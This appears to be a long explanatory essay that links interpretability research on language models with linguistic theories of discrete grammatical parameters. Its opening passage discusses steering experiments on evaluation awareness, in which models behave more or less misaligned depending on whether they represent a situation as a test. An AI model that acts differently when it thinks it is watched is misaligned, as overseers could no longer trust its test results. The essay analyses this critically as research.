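Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how strongly the model represents being tested and one for how suspicious the request looks. Safety tests average (3, 3) and ordinary prompts average (1, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 2). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the second number is above 2, whatever the first is. Subtracting (2, 2) from a harmful test prompt at (3, 3) gives (1, 1), and the model complies. An experimenter might conclude that the model had refused only because it recognised a test, but the refusal depended only on the second number, so subtracting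 (2, 0) would have left it in place.

thezvi reports that steering made Opus 4.6 less likely to mention being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. If so, the model may still have represented the situation as a test when its misuse increased, so its behaviour can't be taken as an estimate of how it would act in deployment.

Results from open models show a similar gap between what the activations encode and what the model says. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for random directions. Steering along the probe's direction could still make a model talk about being tested, but that direction may not be what normally leads to such talk.

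Another reason for caution is that *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, across six steering conditions on Mythos Preview, more awareness generally went with more misaligned behaviour. If suppression worked by removing awareness, versions of the model with less awareness should have behaved worse. Six conditions are too few to establish a relationship, and misuse requests may themselves make a model suspect a test, but the pattern doesn't support that explanation.

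Researchers could test the simple account more directly by checking whether steering changes other judgements that depend on the model's situation. Zhao and colleagues used a similar approach to separate harmfulness from refusal, asking the model whether a request could cause harm. Researchers could also compare steering with prompt changes that make a test more realistic. If steering and the prompt changes shifted the later layers' activations and the model's behaviour in the same way, and equally large pushes along other directions did not, the result would be much harder to explain as a side effect of steering.

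## Discrete parameters in theories of grammar

Experiments on language models have found modes, directions and regions, but no short list of settings that defines a whole model. The principles-and-parameters framework in linguistics, which Noam Chomsky developed in the 1980s, proposes such a list for human languages. It holds that all languages share a set of principles and differ in the settings of a limited number of parameters. *A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology* (Bjerva, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) quotes a passage in which Chomsky compares a child's initial capacity for language to "a fixed network connected to a switch box", where one arrangement of the switches gives Swahili and another gives Japanese.

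### Principles, parameters and clusters

A principle holds in every language. One proposed principle is that grammatical rules depend on the structure of a sentence, not the order of its words. To turn "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had learned to move the first "is" would ask "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Yang (2002), in *The Study of Language and Language Acquisition*, describes an experiment by Crain and Nakayama in which children never made this mistake. Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that would rule out the simpler rule, so they must already know the principle. Geoffrey Sampson and Geoffrey Pullum have challenged this argument.

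Parameters cover what varies between languages. The standard example is the order of a head and its complement. *A language learning model for finite parameter spaces* (Niyogi and Berwick, 1996) finds this example in several theories of grammar. A head is the central word of a phrase, such as a verb or preposition, and its complement is the phrase that completes it, such as the verb's object. English puts heads first ("read the book", "in Tokyo"), and Japanese puts them last. Another parameter determines whether speakers may leave out the subject, as in Italian *parla*, "he or she speaks".

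The theory predicts that a single parameter setting changes a cluster of constructions together. If each parameter controlled only one construction, the list of parameters would merely describe the differences between languages. The head parameter should fix the order inside both verb phrases and prepositional phrases. The null-subject parameter was supposed to explain why Italian speakers can also put the subject after the verb and can ask the equivalent of "Who do you think that will come?", which English speakers reject. A child who learned one of these facts about Italian would then know the others without having to learn them separately.

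### Setting parameters by triggers

A finite list doesn't by itself make learning easy. Forty parameters with two values each allow 2⁴⁰ grammars, or about a trillion, too many for a child to try one by one. Linguists had generally assumed that children rely on triggers, sentences that a learner can analyse only with the right value of some parameter. Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, turned this assumption into the triggering learning algorithm:

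1. Start with some setting of every parameter.
2. Hear a sentence. If the current grammar can analyse it, change nothing.
3. Otherwise, pick one parameter at random and flip it.
4. Keep the new value if the resulting grammar can analyse the sentence, and restore the old one if it can't.

The learner remembers no earlier sentences, and nobody corrects its mistakes. It changes at most one parameter per sentence (the single-value constraint), and keeps the change only if it lets the learner analyze that sentence (the greediness constraint).

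The method works with two parameters. Suppose one parameter places the subject before or after the rest of the clause, and the other places the object before or after the verb. A learner of English who starts with object–verb–subject order hears a subject followed by a verb, as in "Hans sleeps". Only flipping the subject parameter helps, so the learner moves to subject–object–verb order. A sentence such as "Hans buys the book" then leads the learner to flip the object parameter, which gives English word order.

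Gibson and Wexler then added a third parameter, verb-second or V2. In a V2 language such as German, the verb that carries the tense moves to second position in main clauses, whatever comes first. The German for "Yesterday Hans bought the book" has the order "yesterday bought Hans the book". Three parameters give eight grammars, which they name after their underlying order. These are some of the word orders each one allows, with S for subject, V for verb, O for object, Aux for an auxiliary such as "has", and Adv for an adverb:

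| Grammar | Subject, verb and object | With an auxiliary | With an initial adverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO (English) | S V O | S Aux V O | Adv S V O |
| SVO + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux V O, O Aux S V | Adv V S O |
| SOV | S O V | S O V Aux | Adv S O V |
| SOV + V2 (German, Dutch) | S V O, O V S | S Aux O V, O Aux S V | Adv V S O |
| VOS | V O S | Aux V O S | Adv V O S |
| VOS + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux V O, O Aux V S | Adv V O S |
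| OVS | O V S | O V Aux S | Adv O V S |
| OVS + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux O V, O Aux V S | Adv V O S |

V2 makes the evidence ambiguous because all four V2 grammars allow S V O. A learner who hears that order can no longer tell from it where the subject and object start out. In the full set of patterns, no sentence identifies the value of one parameter regardless of how the other two are set.

### How a learner gets stuck

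Suppose a child learning English currently has the grammar VOS + V2. Half of the twelve English sentence patterns in the model, including S V O and S Aux V O, fit this grammar, so they change nothing. The other half begin with an adverb, as in "Yesterday Hans bought the book". The child can't analyse this sentence and tries one flip:

- Turning V2 off gives VOS, which allows only Adv V O S.
- Moving the object gives OVS + V2, which also allows only Adv V O S.
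- Moving the subject gives SVO + V2, which allows only Adv V S O.

None of these grammars allows Adv S V O, so the child restores the old value every time. English differs from the child's grammar in two parameters, and the algorithm changes only one at a time. The same happens with the other five adverb patterns, so the child keeps the VOS + V2 grammar however much English it hears.

A child can also reach this trap from a grammar that has a direct route to English. Suppose the child starts with plain VOS, which can't analyse any English pattern, and the twelve patterns are equally common. The chance that the next sentence moves the child to English is 1/3, the chance of picking the subject parameter, because any sentence then allows the change. Only half of the patterns fit VOS + V2, so the chance of moving to that trap is 1/3 × 6/12, or 1/6. Changing the object parameter never helps. The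 child is therefore twice as likely to reach English as to fall into the trap, and fails with a probability of 1/3.

Gibson and Wexler counted six of the 56 possible pairs of starting and target grammars as unlearnable, because no sequence of triggers led from one to the other. Their count missed pairs in which a sequence exists but the learner may not follow it, as Berwick and Niyogi (1996) pointed out in *Learning from Triggers*. Berwick and Niyogi modeled the learner as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and found twelve pairs in which the learner can fail.

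### Ways out of the trap

Gibson and Wexler preferred to keep the algorithm and change its starting conditions. Every trap in their list has V2 on, while the target has it off. They proposed that V2 starts off and that children can't turn it on until they have had time to set the word-order parameters. A learner at VOS then picks between only two parameters, so each English sentence has a 1/2 chance of leading to English. After ten sentences, the chance of still being at VOS is 1 in 1,024. Because this chance never falls to zero, success is highly probable but not guaranteed.

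It also predicts that children learning German or Dutch pass through a stage without V2. Gibson and Wexler found little evidence for this. Young children learning V2 languages put tensed verbs in second position and untensed ones in their underlying position, which suggests that they already know the rule. If there is an earlier stage, it might come before children combine words.

Dropping greediness is simpler. When a sentence doesn't fit the current grammar, the learner moves to another at random without checking whether that one fits any better. Berwick and Niyogi showed that such a learner never gets stuck, and in this space it also reached the target sooner. They caution that its speed might not carry over to other sets of parameters.

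Larger parameter spaces have traps too. According to Yang, Kohl searched a more realistic space with twelve parameters, which allows 4,096 grammars, and found more than a thousand that the triggering algorithm failed to learn even from the best starting point. Bezalel Elan Dresher proposed a different kind of learner. In the approach defended in *Charting the Learning Path* (Dresher 1999), children look for a specific cue to each parameter and set the parameters in a fixed order, instead of trying to match whole sentences.

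### Discrete grammars, graded confidence

The triggering algorithm also predicts that a learner, who has one grammar at a time, will speak consistently and change abruptly. Yang argues that children do neither. English-speaking children often leave out subjects ("help Daddy"), but much less often than Italian or Chinese children of the same age, which suggests that they haven't temporarily set the parameter as in Italian or Chinese. A Chinese-type grammar also allows speakers to omit objects, yet American children omit far fewer objects than Chinese children do, so their errors don't form the cluster that a wrong setting would produce. Bloom also found no sudden change in the recorded speech of two American children, Adam and Eve, whose use of subjects rose gradually.

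Yang's variational learner keeps the grammars discrete but makes the learner's confidence in them graded. Each possible grammar has a probability p, and all the probabilities add up to 1. For every sentence, the learner picks a grammar at random according to these probabilities and tries to analyse the sentence with it. If γ is the learning rate, the chosen grammar's probability then changes as follows:

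success: p becomes p + γ(1 − p)

failure: p becomes (1 − γ)p

With a confidence of 0.5 and a rate of 0.1, a success raises the confidence to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and a failure lowers it to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If there are only two grammars, the other moves to 0.45 after a success or 0.55 after a failure, so that the total stays at 1. With more grammars, a success lowers the others in proportion, and a failure shares the lost probability among them.

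This learner can't fall into the trap described above. When an English sentence doesn't fit VOS + V2, the learner becomes less likely to use that grammar and more likely to use any of the others, including SVO, which differs from it in two parameters. The learner also doesn't need sentences that only the target grammar allows. In Yang's example, a Dutch child hears some sentences that fit English, some that fit Irish, and a few that fit Hixkaryana, an Amazonian language with OVS order. No single pattern identifies Dutch, but only the Dutch grammar allows all the patterns. In Yang's simulation, the learner converged on Dutch.

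The speed of learning depends on how often the rivals fail. If the target grammar always succeeds and a single rival fails on a share c of sentences, the target's probability rises on average by

γ·c·(1 − p)

per sentence. At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, a rival that fails on 30% of sentences gives an average rise of 0.015. If it fails on only 1%, the rise is 0.0005, thirty times slower. This explains why children can take years to learn a rule that nearly every sentence illustrates. Adult English sentences almost always have subjects, but a grammar that makes subjects optional can analyse those sentences too, so they count little against it.

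The variational model has a problem when a rival grammar allows everything the target grammar allows and more, because the rival never fails and the learner has no reason to abandon it. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) uses a modified variational learner that can handle such cases. It adds a measure of how often children mistake imperatives without a subject, such as "eat your dinner", for statements. In simulations, these mistakes made the learner take longer to abandon a grammar with optional subjects, as Orfitelli and Hyams had proposed in 2012. The simulations show that this mechanism could work, but they can't establish that it is what delays real children.

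The variational learner may also end up with a stable mixture of grammars. If two grammars fail on shares c₁ and c₂ of what the child hears, the probability of the first settles on average at c₂/(c₁ + c₂), which is 0.75 for failure rates of 5% and 15%. Yang uses such mixtures to explain variation among adults and the gradual loss of V2 in the history of English and French. Each sentence still comes from one discrete grammar, and only the proportions change. Counts of children's sentences therefore can't distinguish a child who holds graded confidence in two grammars from one who flips between them every few sentences, as a triggering learner might do when the evidence is inconsistent.

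### How hard the search can be

With forty parameters, a learner can't practically store a separate probability for each grammar, since it would need a trillion of them. Storing one probability per parameter reduces this to forty, but when a sentence fails, the failure doesn't show which setting was responsible. Some researchers have responded with learners that do much more computation on each sentence. Budnick argues that this isn't necessary, and that a generalised version of Yang's learner can succeed in realistic conditions when each sentence supplies only one bit of information, success or failure.

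*The Complexity of Learning Principles and Parameters Grammars* (Andreas, 2018) models a parameter as a choice of one rule from a small group. Its first result is that no method can efficiently learn every possible set of parameters if the learner can ask only whether a string of words is grammatical or whether a proposed grammar is correct. The proof uses a family of languages with N two-way switches in which every setting allows exactly one sentence. Each wrong guess rules out only one grammar, so the learner may need 2ᴺ − 1 questions, which is over a million for 20 switches. The result depends on the kind of evidence, since a child who heard the one grammatical sentence would know every setting at once.

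The second result concerns learners who hear only grammatical sentences, as children mostly do. Andreas shows how to turn 3SAT, a logic problem, into a set of parameters. Each parameter stands for a true-or-false statement, and each sentence is grammatical only if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "parameter 1 is on, or parameter 4 is off, or parameter 7 is on". To find a grammar that allows every sentence heard, the learner has to find settings that meet this requirement for all the sentences at once. No known method does this efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In the third result, which uses a more powerful type of grammar, an efficient learner could also factor large numbers into primes, another problem with no known efficient solution.

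These are worst cases, and Andreas does not claim that human learning is impossible. Children need to learn only the one family of grammars that humans have, which may be much easier than the families he constructed. But his results undermine the idea that a finite list of switches by itself explains how children learn so quickly. Explaining that speed also requires identifying the switches and showing why ordinary sentences reveal their positions.

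### Whether the clusters exist

The linguist Frederick Newmeyer made the best-known case against parameters in the mid-2000s. He argued that the properties proposed to cluster together don't do so when linguists look at more languages, and that linguists then save the theory by adding parameters. If there are hundreds of parameters, he sees no advantage over saying that children learn the rules of their language one by one.

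In the German clause *dass Hans das Buch kauft*, literally "that Hans the book buys", the verb follows its object, but the word for "that" comes before the clause it introduces. Gibson and Wexler themselves conclude that one head parameter can't cover both orders, and that in the worst case each type of phrase needs two parameters of its own. With five types of phrase, that would mean ten parameters instead of two, and 1,024 possible grammars instead of four. A single V2 parameter can't capture the variation between languages either, because Yiddish applies V2 in all clauses with a tensed verb, while German applies it mainly in main clauses.

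One reply accepts that parameters are small. Richard Kayne and others study microparameters, which concern single grammatical words or endings and often distinguish closely related dialects. This fits the facts better, but much of the original prediction is lost, because a parameter that controls only one feature can't explain why several features occur together. Bjerva and colleagues observe that microparameters are very close to the features listed in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of 202 properties of languages.

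Ian Roberts, Anders Holmberg and Theresa Biberauer have tried to keep both large and small parameters by arranging them in hierarchies. The learner first asks whether all heads come last. If only some do, the learner asks about a smaller class, such as verbs, and continues down to individual words if necessary. Languages whose parameters are set near the top have large clusters of properties, and those set further down have exceptions. The hierarchy also limits the number of possible grammars. Five independent yes-or-no parameters allow 32 combinations, but five questions in a chain, where one answer to each ends the search, allow only six outcomes. Gibson and Wexler had reached a related conclusion from learning alone, since their solution works only if children assume by default that their language lacks V2 and consider the alternative later.

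Hierarchies are harder to refute than the original clusters, because a language that breaks a cluster can be placed lower in the hierarchy. They do predict that features tend to occur together across languages, which is true. Bjerva and colleagues found, for example, that languages that put heads last also tend to have many suffixes. Given some of a language's features, their statistical model predicted the missing ones with 97% accuracy. Part of this success may come from common ancestry, since related languages such as Portuguese and Spanish share many features. The model represents each language as a list of real numbers and passes a weighted sum of them through a sigmoid to predict each feature. Strong correlations among yes-or-no features can therefore arise without a discrete parameter causing them.

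## What gradient training produces instead of discrete parameters

In the principles-and-parameters framework, a learner has the list of parameters from the start and only needs to find their values. A language model starts with billions of random weights that don't stand for anything in particular, and researchers have to work out afterwards which features the trained network represents. The two kinds of learner also search differently. The triggering algorithm jumps between a finite number of grammars by flipping one parameter at a time. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves all the weights slightly at each step:

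w becomes w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

where the loss is the model's average surprisal on the training text and η is the learning rate. A weight moves whenever a small change would lower the loss a little, so training doesn't depend on finding one flip that makes a whole sentence grammatical.

### How a weight can come to resemble a parameter

Suppose a single weight w controls word order, and the model puts the verb before the object with probability σ(w). Gradient descent with learning rate η adds η(1 − σ(w)) to w for each verb-first sentence and subtracts ησ(w) for each object-first sentence. If w starts at 0 and η is 1, one verb-first sentence raises w to 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. When w reaches 4, the probability is 0.98, and another verb-first sentence adds only 0.02 to w.

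The weight ends up near an extreme because English is consistent, not because the learning rule pushes weights toward extremes. If a quarter of the sentences put the object first, w would hover around 1.1 (a probability of 0.75), an intermediate setting that a two-valued parameter doesn't have.

A model that learns both English and Japanese can't use w alone, since the two languages need opposite orders. It can use σ(w·x), where x is an activation that is 1 after English text and −1 after Japanese text. With w at 4, the probability of putting the verb first is 0.98 in English and 0.02 in Japanese. The weight is the same for both languages, and the prompt determines the order through x. The network therefore stores a rule for choosing between the orders, rather than one setting per language as a child does in the linguists' account. The choice can also be graded. For example, if a mixed prompt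 gives an x of 0.1, the probability is 0.60.

Some older networks received the language as an explicit input, which is closer to a list of settings. *From Phonology to Syntax* (Bjerva and Augenstein, 2018) studied networks that represent each of 975 languages as a learned vector of 64 numbers. It describes these vectors as continuous versions of Chomsky's parameters and tests whether they encode known properties of the languages. To predict a property of one language, Bjerva and Augenstein copied the value from the language with the most similar vector. For sound systems in a held-out language family, this was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common value. On randomly chosen cases, it did slightly worse than that baseline (71.5% against 75.5%).

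The method compares whole vectors, so it can't show that any of the 64 numbers works as a switch. The vectors also depended on the task. When Bjerva and Augenstein trained a network to turn spelling into pronunciation, the vectors for Norwegian and Danish moved apart, because the two languages have similar spelling but sound very different.

### Grammatical features shared across languages

Current language models don't receive a vector for each language, but they may still represent grammar in a common form. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model and a separate linear probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such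 as number in French. For each probe, they found the 32 latents that most influenced its output, using a gradient method that averages the slope along the path of the change.

Languages overlapped by up to 50% in these latents. Overlap here is the number of latents in common divided by the number that appeared in any of the lists, so two languages with a 50% overlap shared about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so a model doesn't need a balanced mixture of languages to develop shared features.

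Removing every latent shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so a small group carries most of the information the probes use. This ablation affects the probes, not the model's own output. Brinkmann and colleagues mention that some latents with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

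They tested the effect on output by steering with one latent per concept while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For example, a present-tense sentence came out in the past tense. The researchers then gave the translations to the unsteered model and checked whether the probes' answers had changed. A single latent was often enough, but for some concepts it usually failed. The researchers also had to tune the steering strength for particular concepts and languages, and to push the latents well beyond their natural range.

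### Whether related constructions change together

The parameter theory's boldest prediction is that one setting controls a cluster of constructions. If a network had learned the head parameter, changing one internal feature should both move verbs after their objects and turn prepositions into postpositions.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether steering one concept left the others unchanged, and found that changing the tense, gender or number of a translation rarely affected the other two. This shows selectivity but doesn't test the clustering prediction, because no version of the parameter theory predicts that these three should change together. They also compared the latents for different concepts. Two concepts shared 13.9% of their latents on average, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%, which the researchers attribute to words such as the French *il* that mark both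 at once. This hints that clusters might come from the forms of words in the training text.

A direct test would steer a word-order feature while the model writes English and measure the effect on both constructions. It would need to control for steering the model towards Japanese as a whole, which would change everything that differs between the two languages, including vocabulary. Languages that don't fit the cluster, such as German, would be especially informative. If a single feature changed both constructions in English but only one in German, the network would have learned which properties go together in each language rather than a general parameter.

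A two-way distinction in grammar also need not correspond to a two-way setting in the network. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied agreement between nouns and verbs in Pythia-70M, a small English model. Latents for singular nouns and verbs controlled agreement less effectively than those for plural ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model's representation is privative, meaning that it marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. A privative feature needs only one direction, and the model can produce a singular verb by default unless something pushes it toward the plural. The "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar asymmetry.

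### How shared features develop

In the parameter theory, learners start with what all languages share and then add the differences. One bilingual model seems to have developed in the opposite order. In *How LLMs Learn* (Inaba, Inui and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of six points in the training of a 1.8-billion-weight model of English and Japanese. For each latent, they collected up to 50 texts that activated it most. They labeled the latent English or Japanese if at least 90% of those texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise.

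After 100 training steps, most latents were mixed, meaning they responded to both English and Japanese, but only because they responded to apparently random fragments. By step 10,000, many more were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known" and one for the Japanese word for equipment. By the final step, 988,240, mixed latents had become more common again, and many of them had a clear meaning. One responded to English and Japanese passages that define a term.

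This order may partly follow from another of the study's findings, that latents for particular words appear before latents for concepts. English and Japanese share few words, so a latent that responds to a single word will nearly always belong to one language. Inaba and colleagues judged the trend from words to concepts by hand, using only 100 latents at each of six points in training. The points are also too far apart to show whether shared features appear gradually or suddenly, since most of the training lies between the last two.

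### Sudden change from small steps

Gradient descent can produce abrupt learning even though each step is small. The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b, and has to learn a target strength s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². If a and b start equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate

2u(s − u)

u barely changes when it is close to zero, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the size of the other weight. Learning speeds up as u grows, then slows again as u nears its target, s. If s is 1 and both weights start at 0.001, u takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of its target and only another 2.2 to reach 90%.

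A network with several such pairs learns them one after another. A pattern with a strength of 4 reaches half its target after 1.9 units of time, and one with a strength of 1 after 6.9. An observer would see two separate steps, although the weights are continuous and the network has no list of discrete parameters. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed this kind of learning in 2019 and found that hierarchical data leads to distinct transitions.

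Induction heads, a well-known case in transformers, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. After one mention of "Michael Batkin", for example, they make "Batkin" more likely after the next "Michael". An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes each token's identity to the token after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that induction heads form within a short period early in training, and that the model gets much better at using its context at the same time. The two-weight example offers a plausible explanation, since neither head helps much with copying until the other exists.

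In grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones, often suddenly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this in a transformer that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. They identified the circuit that did the addition and measured its strength throughout training. The circuit had been growing steadily long before accuracy on new problems jumped, and the jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. Judged by accuracy alone, the change would have seemed later and more abrupt than it was.

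These experiments studied simple networks or a single mechanism. Inaba and colleagues describe the link between sudden gains in performance and a large model's internal states as an open problem. Such links need checking, because when Rao and colleagues studied misalignment after fine-tuning, they found that a spike in the rotation of the weights did not coincide with the change in behaviour.

### One transition or a series of steps

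If children learn grammar by setting parameters, they might progress in steps, one for each parameter. A model from statistical physics suggests a different pattern. In *Random Language Model*, DeGiuli (2018) generated thousands of random grammars and measured how much structure their sentences had. Each grammar has N hidden categories, comparable to "noun phrase" or "verb", and rules that replace a category with either two categories or a word. Each rule has a weight that determines how often the grammar uses it.

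When all the rules have equal weights, the sentences are completely random. DeGiuli made the weights gradually more unequal and found that the sentences stayed almost random for a while, then quickly became structured. Random sequences far outnumber structured ones, so structure appears only when the rules strongly favour certain choices. This happens when the standard deviation of the weights' logarithms reaches roughly (log N)/√2, where N is the number of categories. With 40 categories this is about 2.6, which makes a typical rule about 14 times stronger or weaker than the median.

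A child who starts with equal weights and adjusts them to match the speech of adults would pass through this transition. DeGiuli suggested that the language around the child could split the transition into several smaller ones, because it favours some rules over others. One of these might fix the order of heads and complements. Parameters would then result from learning, so children would not need to be born with a list of them.

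In *Robustness of the Random Language Model*, Lalegani and De Giuli (2024) tested a bias that made some words more common than others, as in real languages. The bias made the transition come earlier but did not split it. A second bias, with only three levels, had no effect. They also compared the model with records of children's speech, using the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two words that combine with a third also combine with each other. In the children's speech, the coefficient was below 0.01 before the age of 22.5 months and above 0.08 after 24 months. The model showed a similar rise at its transition.

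Lalegani and De Giuli conclude that the evidence fits a single continuous transition better than a series of parameter settings, but their test is weaker than it appears. The bias acted on the choice of words, whereas the order of heads and complements depends on the rules that combine categories. A bias on those rules would test the 2018 suggestion more directly. Entropy and clustering also average over the whole grammar, so they could blur many small steps into one curve. Lalegani and De Giuli accept that a more sensitive measure might reveal discrete rules. A smooth curve also doesn't rule out discrete parameters, since Yang's variational learner has discrete grammars and still improves gradually.

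Physicists also disagree about whether the change is a true phase transition. Nakaishi and Hukushima argued in 2022 that it isn't one for any finite number of categories. Lalegani and De Giuli reply that it becomes sharp as the number of categories grows without limit. They add that the earlier paper's largest grammars had only 10 categories, while theirs had up to 80. On either view, a finite grammar can change steeply but continuously.

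### Near-discrete where language is discrete

Some parts of language leave little room for intermediate cases, such as the agreement rule that makes "a student is crossing" correct and "a student are crossing" incorrect. Others are fuzzy, such as the difference between "fast" and "swift". Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that networks trained on text learn to behave nearly discretely in the first kind of case and continuously in the second. The sigmoid and similar functions make both possible. Sigmoid inputs of −0.5 and 0.5 give 0.38 and 0.62, while inputs of −6 and 6 give 0.002 and 0.998, so a network can produce almost binary behaviour by making these inputs large in magnitude.

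Her evidence comes mostly from interpretability research on grammar. In an older translation network, changing one neuron turned the French for "supported" into the present tense. Changing another turned the Spanish *las partes interesadas*, "the interested parties", from feminine to masculine, but it did so by switching the noun to *partidos*, which means political parties. In BERT, a language model from 2018, one attention head links possessives to their nouns. In the phrase "its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", the head attends from "its" almost entirely to "plant". She also cites a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà in which Gemma 2B used the same circuit for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish.

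However, Boleda calls a network near-discrete if a small part of it is causally involved in processing one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. This definition is about how localised the processing is, so a neuron that made verbs gradually more likely to be plural would qualify even if its activation could take any value between two extremes. The sharply focused attention head is better evidence of discreteness, because its attention goes almost entirely to one word.

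Her examples suggest a stronger test. English allows both "a group of students is crossing" and "a group of students are crossing", but only "is" after "a student". If networks are near-discrete only where language is near-discrete, the activations that control the verb should lie at the extremes after "a student" and between them after "a group of students".

### Evidence that models treat text as continuous

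Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, challenge the idea that models handle language as discrete symbols. They gave each token a duration, which is 1 in ordinary text, and changed attention so that the weight of an earlier token k is proportional to

dₖ × e^(match between token k and the current token)

where dₖ is the duration. They left the model's trained weights unchanged. If the model counted separate symbols, shortening a token should either make no difference or produce nonsense.

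"Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous" treats each token as having a duration that can be shortened. In one test, Llama 3 8B was asked how many fruits appear in a sentence that consists of the word "apple" four times. As the four tokens were shortened together, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities changed smoothly in between. In 200 similar tasks, shortening the tokens produced an average of 2.9 distinct answers, while a discrete account predicts only one. When Llama 2 13B added 24 and 13, shortening the "13" changed the first digit of its answer from 3 to 2, as if it were adding a one-digit number.

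The counting result follows partly from the arithmetic of attention. Four identical tokens with a duration of ½ have the same total weight as two ordinary tokens. Apart from positional information, an attention layer treats the two inputs identically, so an answer of 2 is not surprising. Counting is also a poor test of Boleda's claim, which mainly concerns grammar.

Marro and colleagues also report that models process vectors between those of two real words as meaningful inputs. Researchers could test subject-verb agreement in the same way, by blending the vectors for "student" and "students" in small steps and recording the log-odds of "are" against "is". If the log-odds stayed flat, jumped and then stayed flat again, the model would be treating number as discrete even when its input was not. Janiak and colleagues saw curves of this shape between dissimilar prompts, though not for a single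 grammatical property.

### Networks with discrete states by design

Researchers can also build discrete states into a network. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers, added a library of fixed-length vectors called codes to each layer, and trained the networks further. Whenever a layer with a codebook produces an activation, the network

1. computes the cosine similarity between the activation and every code,
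2. picks the k most similar codes, and
3. passes on the sum of those codes in place of the activation.

Suppose k is 1 and the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Activations of (3, 1) and (3, 2) both become (1, 0), but at (3, 3.1) the output jumps to (0, 1). All information about the activation is lost except which code was chosen. With 10,000 codes and k at 1, that choice carries about 13 bits of information, while 128 numbers stored at a low precision of 4 bits each carry 512.

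Gradient descent cannot train through this step directly, because a small change in the activation usually leaves the choice of code the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Tamkin and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, which treats the choice as fixed when it calculates the slopes. Only the chosen codes are updated. A second term in the loss keeps them close to the activations they replace. The discrete network therefore still learns by small changes to real numbers.

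The first test of the method used a made-up language generated by a machine with 100 known states. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten others and outputs the new state's number as two digits. The network has to predict these digits, and its score is the share of its predicted moves that the machine allows.

| Layers with codebooks | Codes active (k) | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|
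| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 128 | 95.8% |

In the network in the third row, individual codes identified individual states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron. When the researchers replaced the codes in the feed-forward layers with those for another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors. Changing a single layer had much less effect. An experimenter can set this network's internal state cleanly, without choosing how strongly to intervene, but the network is much worse at the task. Performance recovers with 128 active codes, but these can combine in so many ways that the network is discrete in little more than a formal sense.

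Codebooks similarly reduce accuracy on ordinary text. A 410-million-weight model with eight active codes per attention head predicted 46.7% of the next tokens in Wikipedia articles, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million weights did as well as the codebook model. Codes could still control the topic of generated text. Activating a football code in one of the eight places raised the share of texts about football from 7.5% to 47.5%, and activating it in all eight raised the share to 95%. The researchers kept the codes active at every token, so they did not test whether a topic would persist by itself.

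A network with codebooks can have discrete states without having anything like a grammar's parameters. Training determines what the codes mean, each layer has thousands of them, and the network selects codes again at every token.

### Experts as behavioural switches

Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token. This discrete choice is part of the model itself, unlike the threshold on a sparse autoencoder's latent.

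An expert could act as the switch for a mode only if the router kept selecting it for as long as the mode lasted. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) measured how often the selection changes in three open models, which activate 4 of 32 experts, 4 of 128, and 10 of 512. Each model generated 256 tokens per prompt for 100 prompts in each of ten categories, including chat, code, mathematics and several languages. In all three, the set of active experts changed at nearly every token. The choice of experts therefore seems to depend much more on the current token than on any lasting mode.

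An average over all layers could still hide a few experts that matter for one behaviour. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025) looked for experts linked to refusal in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with about 15,000 experts. It compared how active each expert was when the model refused and when it gave two other kinds of response. Only a handful stood out, with the most distinctive in layer 48. Most of the paper's experiments adjusted only the ten highest-ranked experts to limit side effects.

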